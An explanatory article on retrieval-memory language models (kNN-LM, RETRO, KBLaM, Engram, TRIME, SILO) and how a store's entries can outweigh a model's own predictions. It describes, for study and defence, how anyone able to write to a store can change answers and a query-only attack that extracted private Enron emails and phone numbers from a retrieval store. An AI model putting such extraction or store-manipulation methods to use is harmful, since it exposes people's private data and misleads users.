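# Memory-augmented language models: how retrieval memory changes what a model can be made to say

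## What an external memory is and where it enters a language model

A memory-augmented language model consults a store of text or facts while it writes. The store is separate from the model, so whoever runs it can add, delete or rewrite items without retraining the model. Search assistants that read web pages before answering work this way, as do company chatbots that look things up in the company's manuals. Asai, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give the practical case for using a store in *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval*. A model on its own makes factual errors, especially about rarely mentioned subjects. Its knowledge goes out of date, and readers can't easily trace where an answer came from. A store helps with all three problems, but it also gives anyone who can write to it a way to change the model's answers.

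### Predicting tokens and finding similar text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. These probabilities make up the next-word distribution. To write, the system picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model calculates the probabilities using its weights, which are fixed numbers set by training. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training text. In the process, the weights come to encode facts. After "The capital of France is", a trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris", though no single weight stores that fact.

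Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not train on. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token | the tokens before it) ).

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, the same as guessing at random among twenty options each time.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, partly through attention, which adds information to each token's vector from the other tokens whose vectors match it best. A vector that represents a piece of text is called an embedding. Training can arrange embeddings so that related texts lie close together, and a program can then find relevant text by calculating the distances between embeddings.

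Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built an external memory from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which they cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. The retriever, the component that selects passages, used one network to turn each passage z into a vector d(z) and another to turn the question x into a vector q(x). A passage's score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. The probability of retrieving a passage is proportional to exp(d(z)·q(x)). Earlier training on questions with known answers had taught the two networks to give high scores to passages that contain the answer. But the score measures resemblance to the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one. Comparing a question with all 21 million vectors would be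 slow, so the software uses an approximate search, which scales well. Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, could query a database of two trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds.

### What counts as external memory

An external memory is a collection of entries outside the model's weights that the model consults during generation and that people or programs can change without retraining the model. An entry might be a passage, a single fact or a saved note. Lewis and colleagues call such a store non-parametric memory, in contrast to the parametric memory in the weights. Researchers use the word "memory" for very different things, as Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Memory for Large Language Models*. Their survey leaves out memory that works through the prompt, which is the most common kind in deployed systems.

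Facts in the weights don't meet the first and third conditions of the definition. Correcting one requires training the model further or changing its weights by some other calculation. But the model still uses these facts when a store is present. On the Natural Questions benchmark, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer.

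The context window, the text a model can process in one run, is harder to classify. Its contents also lie outside the weights and can change freely. But the model has no collection to search, since everything in the window is already part of its input, and it keeps none of that text for the next session unless a program saves it and feeds it back. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes the window as working memory and treats external stores separately. The two also differ in size. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts up to one million tokens (DeepSeek, 2026), while Lewis and colleagues' Wikipedia store held about 2.1 billion words, from which the system retrieved a handful of passages for each question.

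### Three points of entry

Asai and colleagues sort memory-augmented models by whether the retrieved material enters the calculation at the output, in the intermediate layers or in the input. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the same division. The fact that Anthony Burgess wrote the novel *The Pianoplayers* can illustrate all three routes.

At the output layer, the store holds next words. To build it, the system runs over the sentence "*The Pianoplayers* is a novel by Anthony Burgess" and, at every position, saves an embedding of the words so far together with the word that follows. One entry therefore pairs the embedding of "*The Pianoplayers* is a novel by" with the word "Anthony". When the model later writes "The author of *The Pianoplayers* is", the embedding of those words lies near the saved one, so the retriever returns "Anthony" and the system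 mixes it into the next-word distribution. The mixing weight (λ) sets the share that retrieved words receive. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) describes a nearest-neighbour language model that works this way. It needs no extra training, but it does need an entry for every token of the stored text, so its index is very large. *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) points out that the entry also plays no part in the model's own reasoning. It can raise the probability of "Anthony", but it helps little in answering whether the book's author also composed music.

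Retrieved material can enter the model's calculation in its inner layers. RETRO, built by Borgeaud and colleagues, encodes retrieved passages as vectors and has additional attention layers that draw on them as the model writes. *KBLaM* (2024) does something similar with single facts. The Burgess fact starts out as a triple (*The Pianoplayers*, author, Anthony Burgess). An encoder converts the triple into two vectors, a key and a value, and small learned adapters fit them to each attention layer. When the model processes a question about who wrote the book, the question's vectors match the key, which brings the value into the calculation. Every stored fact is available at every layer, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of facts. *AtlasKV* (2025) reduces this to growth with the cube root of that number, so the computation for a billion facts is proportional to a thousand.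 The drawback of using the inner layers is that the builder must be able to alter the model's architecture, and designs like RETRO also need substantial training.

The prompt is the simplest route. The retriever finds a passage that names Burgess as the author, and the system joins it to the question, "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?". The model then processes the two together as ordinary text. In Lewis and colleagues' version the model worked through each of the top few passages separately, and the system averaged the results according to the retriever's probabilities:

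p(answer | question) ≈ the sum over passages of p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage).

A passage that the retriever ranked highly therefore counted for more in the average. Many later systems skip the averaging and put all the retrieved passages into one long input. That uses up the context window and increases the computation for each run, but it works with any model. It is often the only choice. *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* observes that developers who rent a model through an online interface usually cannot access its inner layers or its output distribution, but they can still write the prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, has become the usual name for putting retrieved passages in the prompt.

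### Who can write to the store

Who can write to a store is a separate question from where its entries join the calculation. In the most closed systems, only the operator can add entries, as when a manufacturer loads its own repair manuals. At the other extreme, a search assistant's store is in effect the web, so anyone who publishes a page adds an entry that the retriever may pick. Many systems fall in between. Lewis and colleagues chose and loaded their copy of Wikipedia themselves, but volunteers had written every passage in it. Identifying who can write to a store therefore requires tracing the text back to its original writers, beyond whoever loaded it.

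The model can also write to the memory. The agents that Liang and colleagues survey (models that carry out long tasks with tools) save records of what they have done and read them later, and some consumer assistants keep notes about their users in the same way. An outsider can influence such a store without having access to it, by supplying the text from which the model makes its notes.

### A hard case: DeepSeek's Engram

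Engram, a design that researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026, is a good test of the definition. Its makers call it memory, the model reads from it at every token, and it can sit in a different part of the computer from the rest of the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced it so that a model would not have to reassemble common names and phrases from their parts each time they come up. DeepSeek has since built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar lookup table.

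Engram is a very large table of vectors with a fixed rule for finding rows. The module first merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple". At each token, it then takes the last two tokens, the last three and, in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the last four. A hash function, which is fixed arithmetic that turns a sequence into a row number, picks a row for each sequence. Different sequences can land on the same row, so the module uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table. Sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share a row in the others. DeepSeek reports that each table has about 16 million rows. One lookup fetches 24 rows of 256 numbers. The model has two such modules, which together hold 196 billion numbers, compared with 552 billion in the rest of the model.

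The module strings the retrieved rows together into one vector e. Two learned matrices turn e into a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e. The key decides how much of the value gets through. If h is the model's own vector at that token and d is its length, the original design computes a gate

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d ),

where norm rescales a vector to a standard size and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The module then adds α × v to the model's calculation (after a small smoothing step that DeepSeek dropped from the released model). Rows that do not suit the context get a small gate and have little effect.

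Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, traced the lookups in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for the question about *The Pianoplayers*. The gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". The model answered "Anthony Burgess", but when the researchers compressed the table to roughly one bit per number, it answered "Ellen Gilchrist".

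The table stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues report that setting the whole table to zero lowered the model's score on PopQA, a benchmark about little-known people and things, by 36.8 points from 52.4. Its answers were still well formed but factually wrong. In a similar earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, their first 27-billion-parameter model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual benchmarks but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text. They warn that switching off a part the model trained with adds some noise, though that could hardly explain a gap this wide.

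Engram resembles an external memory in that the model consults it during generation and it can be stored on separate hardware. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion parameters in the host computer's ordinary memory, off the graphics processors, and lost less than 3% in speed. But the numbers in the table are weights, which are adjusted gradually in training like the model's other weights and stay fixed afterwards in normal use. Zhoubian and colleagues classify both Engram and the nearest-neighbour language model as explicit, long-term memory that changes only in training. That grouping omits the difference that matters for who can change a model's answers. An entry in a nearest-neighbour store is a context and a word, so someone can find it and delete it. KBLaM is more like Engram, since both feed vectors into the model's inner layers, but KBLaM's vectors are made from written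 triples, which an operator can correct and encode again. An Engram row has no underlying text to correct. It is 256 numbers that are meaningful only in combination with the matrices trained alongside them. One row may serve several unrelated phrases, and the Burgess fact is spread over many rows.

Specialists can nonetheless rewrite facts in these tables by calculation. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) stored facts about individual users in small Engram models by working out the numbers for the 16 or so rows that a given phrase calls up. The model's loss on unrelated text stayed the same to four decimal places. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) worked at a larger scale, on LongCat-Flash-Lite. Its method has the model produce several phrasings of a fact, then searches for a change to the memory's output that makes the new answer likely under all of them. It then solves for the row changes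 that come closest to producing that output change, with a penalty on altering rows that many other phrases use. After 2,000 edits, the model favored the new fact in 99.5% of tests with the original wording and 97.0% with fresh wordings.

A simpler method in the same experiments adjusted only the rows that the original wording looked up. It worked 99.0% of the time on that wording but only 59.1% of the time on paraphrases, because a different phrasing looks up different rows, which is why the more complex method is needed. Edits can also cause errors on unrelated questions that use the same rows. Over 92% of the new errors that EngramEdit introduced on unrelated questions involved a row it had changed, which suggests that the isolation Li measured on ordinary text does not fully hold after thousands of edits.

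So the table is editable in the same sense as the rest of a model's weights. The editor needs the model's files, a way to compute how its outputs respond to each change, and permission to replace the copy that other people use. Cai and colleagues advise restricting that permission to authorised users. Someone who can only publish a web page or send the assistant a message can affect the table only if that text ends up in the training data.

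## Mixing retrieved words into the prediction

The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, is the easiest design to analyse, because a single number sets how far the store can change the output. Khandelwal and colleagues took a trained model with 247 million weights and, without changing the weights, mixed its next-word distribution with a second one calculated from retrieved entries.

### From stored contexts to a second distribution

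Each entry in the store pairs the model's vector for the words so far, called the key, with the word that came next. For WikiText-103, a benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, the store held 103 million entries, each with a key of 1,024 numbers. A model computes several vectors for the same words, and the choice of which to use as the key affects perplexity. On the validation text, perplexity was 16.06 with a vector from partway through the last layer and 17.07 with that layer's output. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) offers a way to choose without trying every option. The average distance between the vectors that a layer produces for different texts predicts how well that layer's vectors will work as keys.

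When the model writes, the system takes the vector for the current text and retrieves the k entries with the nearest keys (k was 1,024 in these experiments). The distance d between two vectors is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. Each retrieved entry gets a weight of exp(−d), so near entries count for more than distant ones. The system then adds up the weights for each word:

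p_kNN(word) = (sum of exp(−d) over the retrieved entries with that next word) ÷ (sum of exp(−d) over all retrieved entries).

A softmax over negative distances turns the retrieved entries into word probabilities. A word that appears in none of these entries gets a probability of zero. The weights fall so steeply with distance that one entry can take nearly all of the probability. One test passage described a New Zealand rugby team's tour of 1888–89 and broke off after "a significant impact on the". The nearest entry came from another passage about the same team, in which the captain had a lasting impact on the "development" of the game. That entry received 99.8% of the retrieved probability, and entries that shared only the phrase "impact on the" received almost none. The correct word was "development", to which the model alone had given a probability of 12.4%.

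The last step is the mixing. If p_LM is the model's own distribution, the final one is

p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM.

With the mixing weight λ at 0.25, the probability of "development" rises from 0.124 to 0.34.

### When the retrieved word wins

Suppose a company moved its head office from Paris to Lyon after the model's training ended, and the store contains the company's current documents. The text so far is "The company's head office is in". The model alone gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.05. Every retrieved entry has "Lyon" as its next word, so p_kNN is 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Paris".

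| Mixing weight | Paris | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 | 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2875 |
| λ = 0.65 | 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.6675 |

At 0.25, the old answer is still the most likely, but with the entries, a system that picks words at random according to their probabilities would write "Lyon" 29% of the time instead of 5%. At 0.65, "Lyon" is by far the most likely answer.

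The general rule follows from the formula. Let a be the model's probability for its own favourite word and b its probability for the word in the entries. If the entries are unanimous, their word wins when

λ + (1 − λ)b > (1 − λ)a, which is the same as λ/(1 − λ) > a − b.

In the example the gap a − b is 0.55, so "Lyon" wins once λ passes about 0.355. At λ = 0.25, λ/(1 − λ) is one third, so unanimous entries win only where the model's own word leads by less than about 33 percentage points. When λ is above 0.5, unanimous entries win however confident the model is, because λ/(1 − λ) is then greater than 1 and the gap can't be.

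Retrieved entries have less effect when they disagree. If "Lyon" leads "Paris" by g in the retrieved distribution, the condition becomes λg > (1 − λ)(a − b). At λ = 0.65, a lead of 54 percentage points is enough for "Lyon" to win whatever probabilities the model assigns. Near-complete agreement seems to be common, at least with larger models. *Memory Decoder* (2025) reports that retrieved distributions typically give a non-zero probability to only two or three tokens out of about 50,000. The top token received 93% on average with vectors from GPT-2-Large, a model of the same generation as Khandelwal and colleagues' own, and about 50% with vectors from the smallest GPT-2.

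Khandelwal and colleagues found that the two values of λ in the table gave the best perplexity. The lower value was best for a store of the same kind of text the model had trained on, and the higher value was best for a store from a domain new to the model. The best value also rose as the store grew. So a developer who adds a store on a subject new to the model and tunes λ only for good prediction can easily end up above 0.5, where unanimous entries outweigh the model's weights whether or not the entries are true.

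Stronger models seem to work best when retrieval gets a smaller share of the prediction. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tried shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with a store of Wikipedia text, news and reviews. The best share was 0.2 for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B, two open models with about seven billion weights each. At 0.1, retrieved entries that all agree on a word make it the top prediction only if the model prefers any other word to it by less than about 11 percentage points.

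### What the store did for prediction

On WikiText-103 the store lowered test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, the best result on that benchmark at the time. The entries came from the model's training text, so the store added no new data.

In another experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues tested whether looking text up could replace training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on all 3 billion tokens reached 15.17. When they gave the first model a store of the 3 billion tokens, it reached 13.73. A store of about 1.6 billion tokens was enough to beat the model trained on all 3 billion.

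Changing only the store can also adapt a model to a new domain. In one experiment, a model trained on Wikipedia did badly on a collection of books, with a perplexity of 34.84. A store made from other books lowered that to 20.47. A model trained on books from the start reached 11.89, so the store closed a little over 60% of the gap.

These are 2019 results with small models, and later gains are smaller. In Geng and colleagues' replication, the matching store lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 9.74, and Llama-3-8B's from 9.70 to 9.32. A store of mathematics textbooks raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on the same text to 11.33. Storing and searching the data also takes substantial resources. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the WikiText-103 store takes up nearly 500 gigabytes even for the smallest GPT-2, and proposes training a network to imitate the retriever's distributions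 instead. This avoids the storage and search, but the network holds what it learned in its weights, so an operator can no longer find and delete an individual entry.

### Why looking up old training text helps

Surprisingly, a model can benefit from looking up text it has already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that this is because recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word. "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" have the same likely continuations, and a model can place the two phrases close together even if it can't predict the title of a book he wrote. The store then supplies the missing word. To test whether the model's weights could replace the store, they trained a model until it predicted every word of its training text perfectly, then mixed its output with the original model's. This improved perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the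 store.

Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, found that much of the gain has little to do with retrieval. The store's keys come from a different point in the last layer than the vector the model normally uses for its prediction. Xu and colleagues removed the store and trained a second output layer on the vector used for the keys. Mixing the two outputs lowered perplexity from 21.75 to 20.35, compared with 19.17 for the full store. They estimate that this recovers about 55% of the gain without retrieval. Search errors contributed a further part of the gain. Exact search gave a worse perplexity (19.74) than the usual approximate search, possibly because the errors stop the system from fitting its training text too closely.

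These findings apply to a store that repeats the training data. They don't explain the books result, where the store held text that was new to the model. New text is the case that matters for changing what a model says.

Researchers also disagree about which words benefit. Khandelwal and colleagues thought that the store helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* by sorting words by how often they occurred in the store. Mixing raises a word's probability exactly when p_kNN is higher than p_LM, whatever the value of λ. On average, p_kNN was higher for words with more than about 100,000 occurrences and lower for rarer words, most clearly for those with under 1,000. For most rare words, the search retrieved no entry with the right word. Rare words' entries are scattered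 among entries for other words, and compressing the keys to save space distorts them more than it distorts those of common words.

Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, got a more favourable result on a different test. They gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which had the higher probability. For relative clauses made up of rare words, adding a store raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 41% to 70%. For clauses with common words, accuracy rose from 89% to 95%, so the gap narrowed but did not close. Most of the benefit came from retrieved sentences with the same grammatical structure, while similarity of meaning alone did little.

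The two results are probably compatible. An entry can help with the grammar of a sentence without containing the sentence's rare words, but the memory can't supply a rare name unless the search finds an entry with that name. The override rule also depends on the search finding the right entry, so an entry that corrects a fact about an obscure person has no effect if the search returns 1,024 others.

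### SILO: legally risky text in a removable store

If a store can stand in for training text, a developer could keep troublesome text out of the weights. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tried this with copyrighted and private material in *SILO Language Models*. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights on text with low legal risk, which in their main version meant permissively licensed software and public-domain documents such as court decisions and old books. Riskier text, such as recent books, news and emails, went into a kNN-LM store that the model consults only while running. An author who objects can have a work deleted from the store, after which it no longer contributes to any prediction. The system can also show which stored passage raised the probability of a given word.

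Min and colleagues measured perplexity on eight kinds of text, most of them unlike the training data. The model alone averaged 19.0. Adding a store of the same kind of text as the test lowered the average to 12.0, close to the 11.3 of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on high-risk text. Placing a retrieved passage in the prompt instead lowered it only to 16.9. With its store, SILO did better than Pythia on emails and clinical notes but remained well behind on books, at 17.4 against 12.6. The comparison somewhat favours SILO, since each store held up to a billion tokens of matching text and Pythia had no store. Pythia also improves when given one, and SILO runs considerably slower than a model without a store.

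The SILO paper tested deletion with the seven Harry Potter books. It measured how well SILO predicted each book with the other six in the store, and then with those six removed. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 with no store at all, so deletion eliminated about four fifths of the reduction in perplexity that the store had provided.

Min and colleagues argue only that credit and deletion would strengthen a defence of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying. SILO does not remove the need for permission to use a copyrighted work, and the model can still copy a stored passage word for word.

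### Better perplexity, but not better writing or reasoning

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. The model receives the true next word after each prediction, but when it generates text, it has to continue from its own words. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, compared the smallest GPT-2 with and without a store. The store lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. The researchers then had both versions continue Wikipedia passages and asked three professional editors to judge 45 pairs of continuations each. The editors preferred the version without the store 51% of the time. They often disagreed with one another, and both versions wrote poorly, so the comparison could have missed a small difference. But automatic measures of quality showed no consistent gain either. TRIME, a variant that trains the model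 together with its store, also showed no consistent gain.

Wang and colleagues found that mixing in retrieved words made the correct word less likely at 58% of positions. Perplexity can still fall, because the gains are much larger than the losses. At λ = 0.25, a correct word that is missing from the retrieved entries loses only a quarter of its probability. In Khandelwal and colleagues' example of a passage about Anzac Day, the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.025 and the entries gave it 0.995. Mixing raises it to 0.27, nearly eleven times the model's figure. Perplexity depends on the average logarithm of these probabilities, so one such gain offsets about eight of the largest possible losses. For a reader, though, one very well predicted word does not make up for several slightly worse ones. Wang and colleagues also found that the retrieved distribution became less certain,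 relative to the model's own, as the generated text grew longer. This is probably because the system was searching with the model's own sentences, which resembled the stored text less and less.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the store helps a model answer questions, using three models of seven to eight billion weights and 22 datasets. On tasks that mostly reward matching familiar patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive, the store often helped slightly. This fits SILO's results, in which average accuracy on ten classification tasks rose from 57.0% to 71.1%. On tasks that require combining several facts or calculating, the store mostly lowered performance, usually by a little. Llama-2-7B fell from 41.8% to 38.3% on a set of hard science questions and from 14.8% to 12.1% on school mathematics problems. When Geng and colleagues chose λ to maximize the probability of the correct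 answers on two of the question sets, the best value was close to zero.

In one of their examples, the question was which supermarket chain is the largest in the UK. The model alone correctly answered "Tesco", but the retriever found a news item in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda", and the mixed system answered "Asda". The entry was accurate and nobody had planted it, but it resembled the question closely enough to change the answer. Another question was how many musical instruments there are among three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The retrieved entries supplied numbers from unrelated sums, and the answer changed from 11 to 10.

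Better search would fix only some of the errors. Geng and colleagues built stores in which the correct answer was always among the retrieved entries. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions, and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two articles. More than half of the answers were still wrong, because other entries competed with the right one.

Their largest store held 610 million tokens, and they note that bigger models might behave differently. *kNNProxy* (2026) still lists weak multi-step reasoning and little help with rare words as the known limits of kNN-LM. It uses the method to detect machine-written text, with a store of examples that brings a small model's predictions closer to those of a stronger one.

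### Private text can leak from the store

A store of emails or clinical notes improves prediction by making the words in those documents more likely, which also makes the documents easier for an outsider to extract. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, measured this with about 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. Their attacker could send text to the system and see its completions and perplexities, but had no access to the store or the weights. To extract phone numbers, email addresses and web links, the attacker prompted the system with text that often comes before such details. To extract whole emails, the attacker used random text from the web. In both cases, the attacker then used a score to pick out the completions most likely to be copies.

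| Where the private emails were | Perplexity on unseen emails | Personal details extracted | Close matches to whole emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| In the weights, through further training | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| In the store | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| In both | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that a store of private text leaks more than training on private text does. In their results, the store leaked more personal details, by a margin of seven, but slightly fewer whole emails. They tested a small GPT-2, so the ranking may not hold for other models. Still, their table shows that keeping private text out of the weights does not keep it private if the public can query a system that retrieves it.

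Raising λ improved perplexity but increased leakage, so the setting that gives an operator's corrections more weight also exposes more of the stored text. Retrieving more entries at a time improved perplexity and reduced leakage, because each private entry then had less influence on the prediction.

Personal details are fairly easy to protect because software can recognise a phone number or an email address. When Huang and colleagues replaced all such details with random public ones, in both the store and the text used for further training, the attack recovered none, and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. When they cleaned only the store, and the model handling the queries had trained on the original emails, the attacker still extracted between 16 and 23 details from its weights.

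Confidential content with no recognisable form is much harder to remove. Huang and colleagues replaced the private store with public text but kept the model that had trained on the emails. Perplexity rose to 21.46, worse than the same model without a store, and the attack still produced 561 close matches.

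## Training a model to use its memory

A kNN-LM adds its store only after the model has been trained. That training teaches the model to predict the next word from its weights alone and does not optimise its vectors for search. Contexts with the same next word often have vectors close together, but only as a by-product of learning to predict. A model trained with a memory might arrange its vectors better for search and make better use of what the search returns.

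The size of the store makes training difficult. Every training step changes the model's weights a little, which changes the vector the model would compute for each stored context. To keep the stored vectors current, the system would have to run the model over all 100 million contexts and rebuild the search index after each of several hundred thousand steps. Researchers have avoided this by building a small memory out of the training batch, by refreshing the large index only occasionally, or by keeping the retriever's vectors fixed.

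### TRIME: the training batch as memory

*Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation* (Zhong, Lei and Chen, 2022) introduced TRIME, which needs no large index during training. It draws its memory from the batch, the set of texts that a model processes together before each adjustment of its weights. The model already computes a vector at every position in these texts, and TRIME treats each position as a memory entry like those in kNN-LM. The entries are never out of date, because the model computes them afresh for each batch. Each adjustment takes into account how the model encodes both the entries and the current text, so training can improve the entries too.

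An ordinary language model has a learned vector E_w for every word w in its vocabulary. If f(c) is its vector for the context c, it gives w a probability proportional to exp(E_w · f(c)). TRIME adds a term for every entry that has w as its next word:

p(w | c) ∝ exp(E_w · f(c)) + the sum of exp(sim(c, c_j)) over the entries c_j whose next word is w.

The similarity sim(c, c_j) is the inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one for each context, divided by √d. As in kNN-LM, vectors taken from partway through the last layer work best. Dividing each word's score by the total over all words gives its probability.

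Training raises the probability of the word that came next. With this formula, it can do so by moving the context's vector towards that word's own vector or towards other contexts in the batch that had the same next word. It also pushes the context away from entries with different next words, since those entries add to the total. If no entry has the correct next word, training can raise only the word's ordinary term. Zhong and colleagues used the ordinary objective for the first 5% of training because training was unstable without this warm-up.

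### Filling the batch

What the model learns depends on which texts share a batch. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memory and prepare batches differently for each.

Local memory consists of the earlier tokens in the same segment, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. It needs no change to the batches. It has a benefit even though attention already gives the model access to these tokens.

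Long-term memory consists of earlier segments of the same document, which fall outside the attention window. To learn to use this memory, the model must be trained on batches that contain consecutive segments of a document.

A search of external memory, the large store, returns the closest matches among 100 million entries. Random batches are poor practice for using it because random texts have little in common. Zhong and colleagues therefore grouped similar segments with BM25, a long-established search formula that scores two texts by the words they share. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less, and the formula corrects for length. The procedure starts from a random segment, looks up its 20 most similar segments and appends the best one not yet used. It then repeats the search from that segment. When all 20 have been used, it starts again from another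 random segment. Finally, it cuts the resulting chain into equal batches.

Even then, the model mostly used local memory and neglected the other segments. Zhong and colleagues fixed this by removing local memory from the calculation 90% of the time. They chose that rate by testing a very small model with 7 million weights. With a large store, its perplexity was 54.33 when local memory was always present, 41.50 when they removed it 90% of the time and 41.86 when they always removed it. The other parts of the recipe matter about equally. The small model's perplexity rose from 41.50 to 45.71 with random batches in place of BM25 ones, and to 45.15 when training could not adjust the entries' vectors.

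### No fixed cap on the memory's share

In kNN-LM, λ sets the store's share of the prediction in advance. TRIME puts the vocabulary terms and the memory terms into one total, so the share changes from word to word. Let V be the sum of the vocabulary terms and M the sum of the memory terms. The TRIME formula is then the same as mixing two distributions with a memory share of

s = M / (V + M).

M is small when nothing in the memory resembles the context, so the model's own prediction barely changes. When some entries match very closely, M can far exceed V, which brings s close to 1.

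In the example of the company that moved from Paris to Lyon, the model alone gives "Paris" 0.60 and "Lyon" 0.05, and every entry has "Lyon" as its next word. If the entries are a weak match and M is a ninth of V, then s is 0.1 and "Lyon" gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. If they are a strong match and M is four times V, then s is 0.8, "Lyon" gets 0.81 and "Paris" gets 0.12. Nobody set s in either case, so an operator who wants to limit how far entries can override the weights has no single number to lower. Entries that closely match a context can outweigh even a very confident prediction from the model.

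In practice, Zhong and colleagues brought λ back for the large store. A training batch for their main model supplied about 25,000 entries, while the store has about 100 million, from which the search returns the 1,024 most similar. The similarity scores at test time are therefore distributed differently from those in training. Zhong and colleagues think that the ranking of the entries remains sound but that their scores no longer fit well in the same total as the vocabulary terms. They rescale the scores with a tuned constant, compute a separate distribution from the memory alone, and mix it with TRIME's output:

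p_final = (1 − λ)·p_TRIME + λ·p_memory.

Since p_TRIME already contains a memory share s, the total memory share is λ + (1 − λ)s. This is at least λ, whereas in kNN-LM the memory share is exactly λ.

### The gains, and a learned dependence

On WikiText-103, an ordinary model with 247 million weights had a test perplexity of 18.70. Adding local memory only at test time lowered it to 18.26, and training with local memory lowered it to 17.76, with no loss of speed. With the full store, TRIME reached 15.41, compared with 16.23 for a kNN-LM that also had a memory of recent text added at test time.

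Part of the improvement comes from better search. In tests with the 7-million-weight models, the nearest entry had the correct next word 27.6% of the time with TRIME and 25.8% with kNN-LM. The gain was largest for rare words, where kNN-LM is weak. For words that occurred at most ten times in the validation text, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 240, compared with 196 for kNN-LM and 172 for TRIME.

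The training also helped when the model used a store it had not trained with. Zhong and colleagues gave models trained on Wikipedia a store made from books and tested them on other books. Perplexity was 32.87 with kNN-LM and 27.84 with TRIME. The training seems to teach the model to use similar contexts in general, which would apply equally to entries that someone adds later.

That habit has a cost when the memory is missing. Zhong and colleagues tested each model with each combination of memories, this time on the validation text:

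| Memory used in training | Tested with local memory only | Local and long-term | Local, long-term and external |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 17.10 | 17.17 | 17.40 |
| Long-term | 17.12 | 17.01 | 16.48 |
| External | 17.99 | 17.80 | 15.51 |

The model trained with a large store performs best of the three when it has one, but worst when it has only local memory. Its perplexity is then 17.99, barely better than the 18.04 of an ordinary model with no memory. The model trained only with local memory also does worse with a kind of memory it wasn't trained to use. Adding the large store raised its perplexity from 17.10 to 17.40, although the same store lowers the ordinary model's from 18.04 to 16.40.

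The table shows that the memory available in use should resemble the memory in training, and that an operator cannot remove the store from an externally trained model and expect the performance of one trained without it. It does not show that facts moved from the weights into the store. The externally trained model used local memory in only a tenth of its training, so it was poorly prepared to rely on local memory alone when the store was removed. Its perplexity without the store was also no worse than the ordinary model's.

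### Refreshing the index during training: REALM and Atlas

TRIME's batch is only a substitute for the store. Other designs search the real store throughout training and accept a slightly outdated index. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) searches Wikipedia, split into about 13 million passages, while learning to fill in hidden words. For each sentence, the model retrieves several passages, predicts the hidden words with the help of each one, and averages the predictions, weighted by the retriever's probabilities. Lewis and colleagues' system later did much the same with answers.

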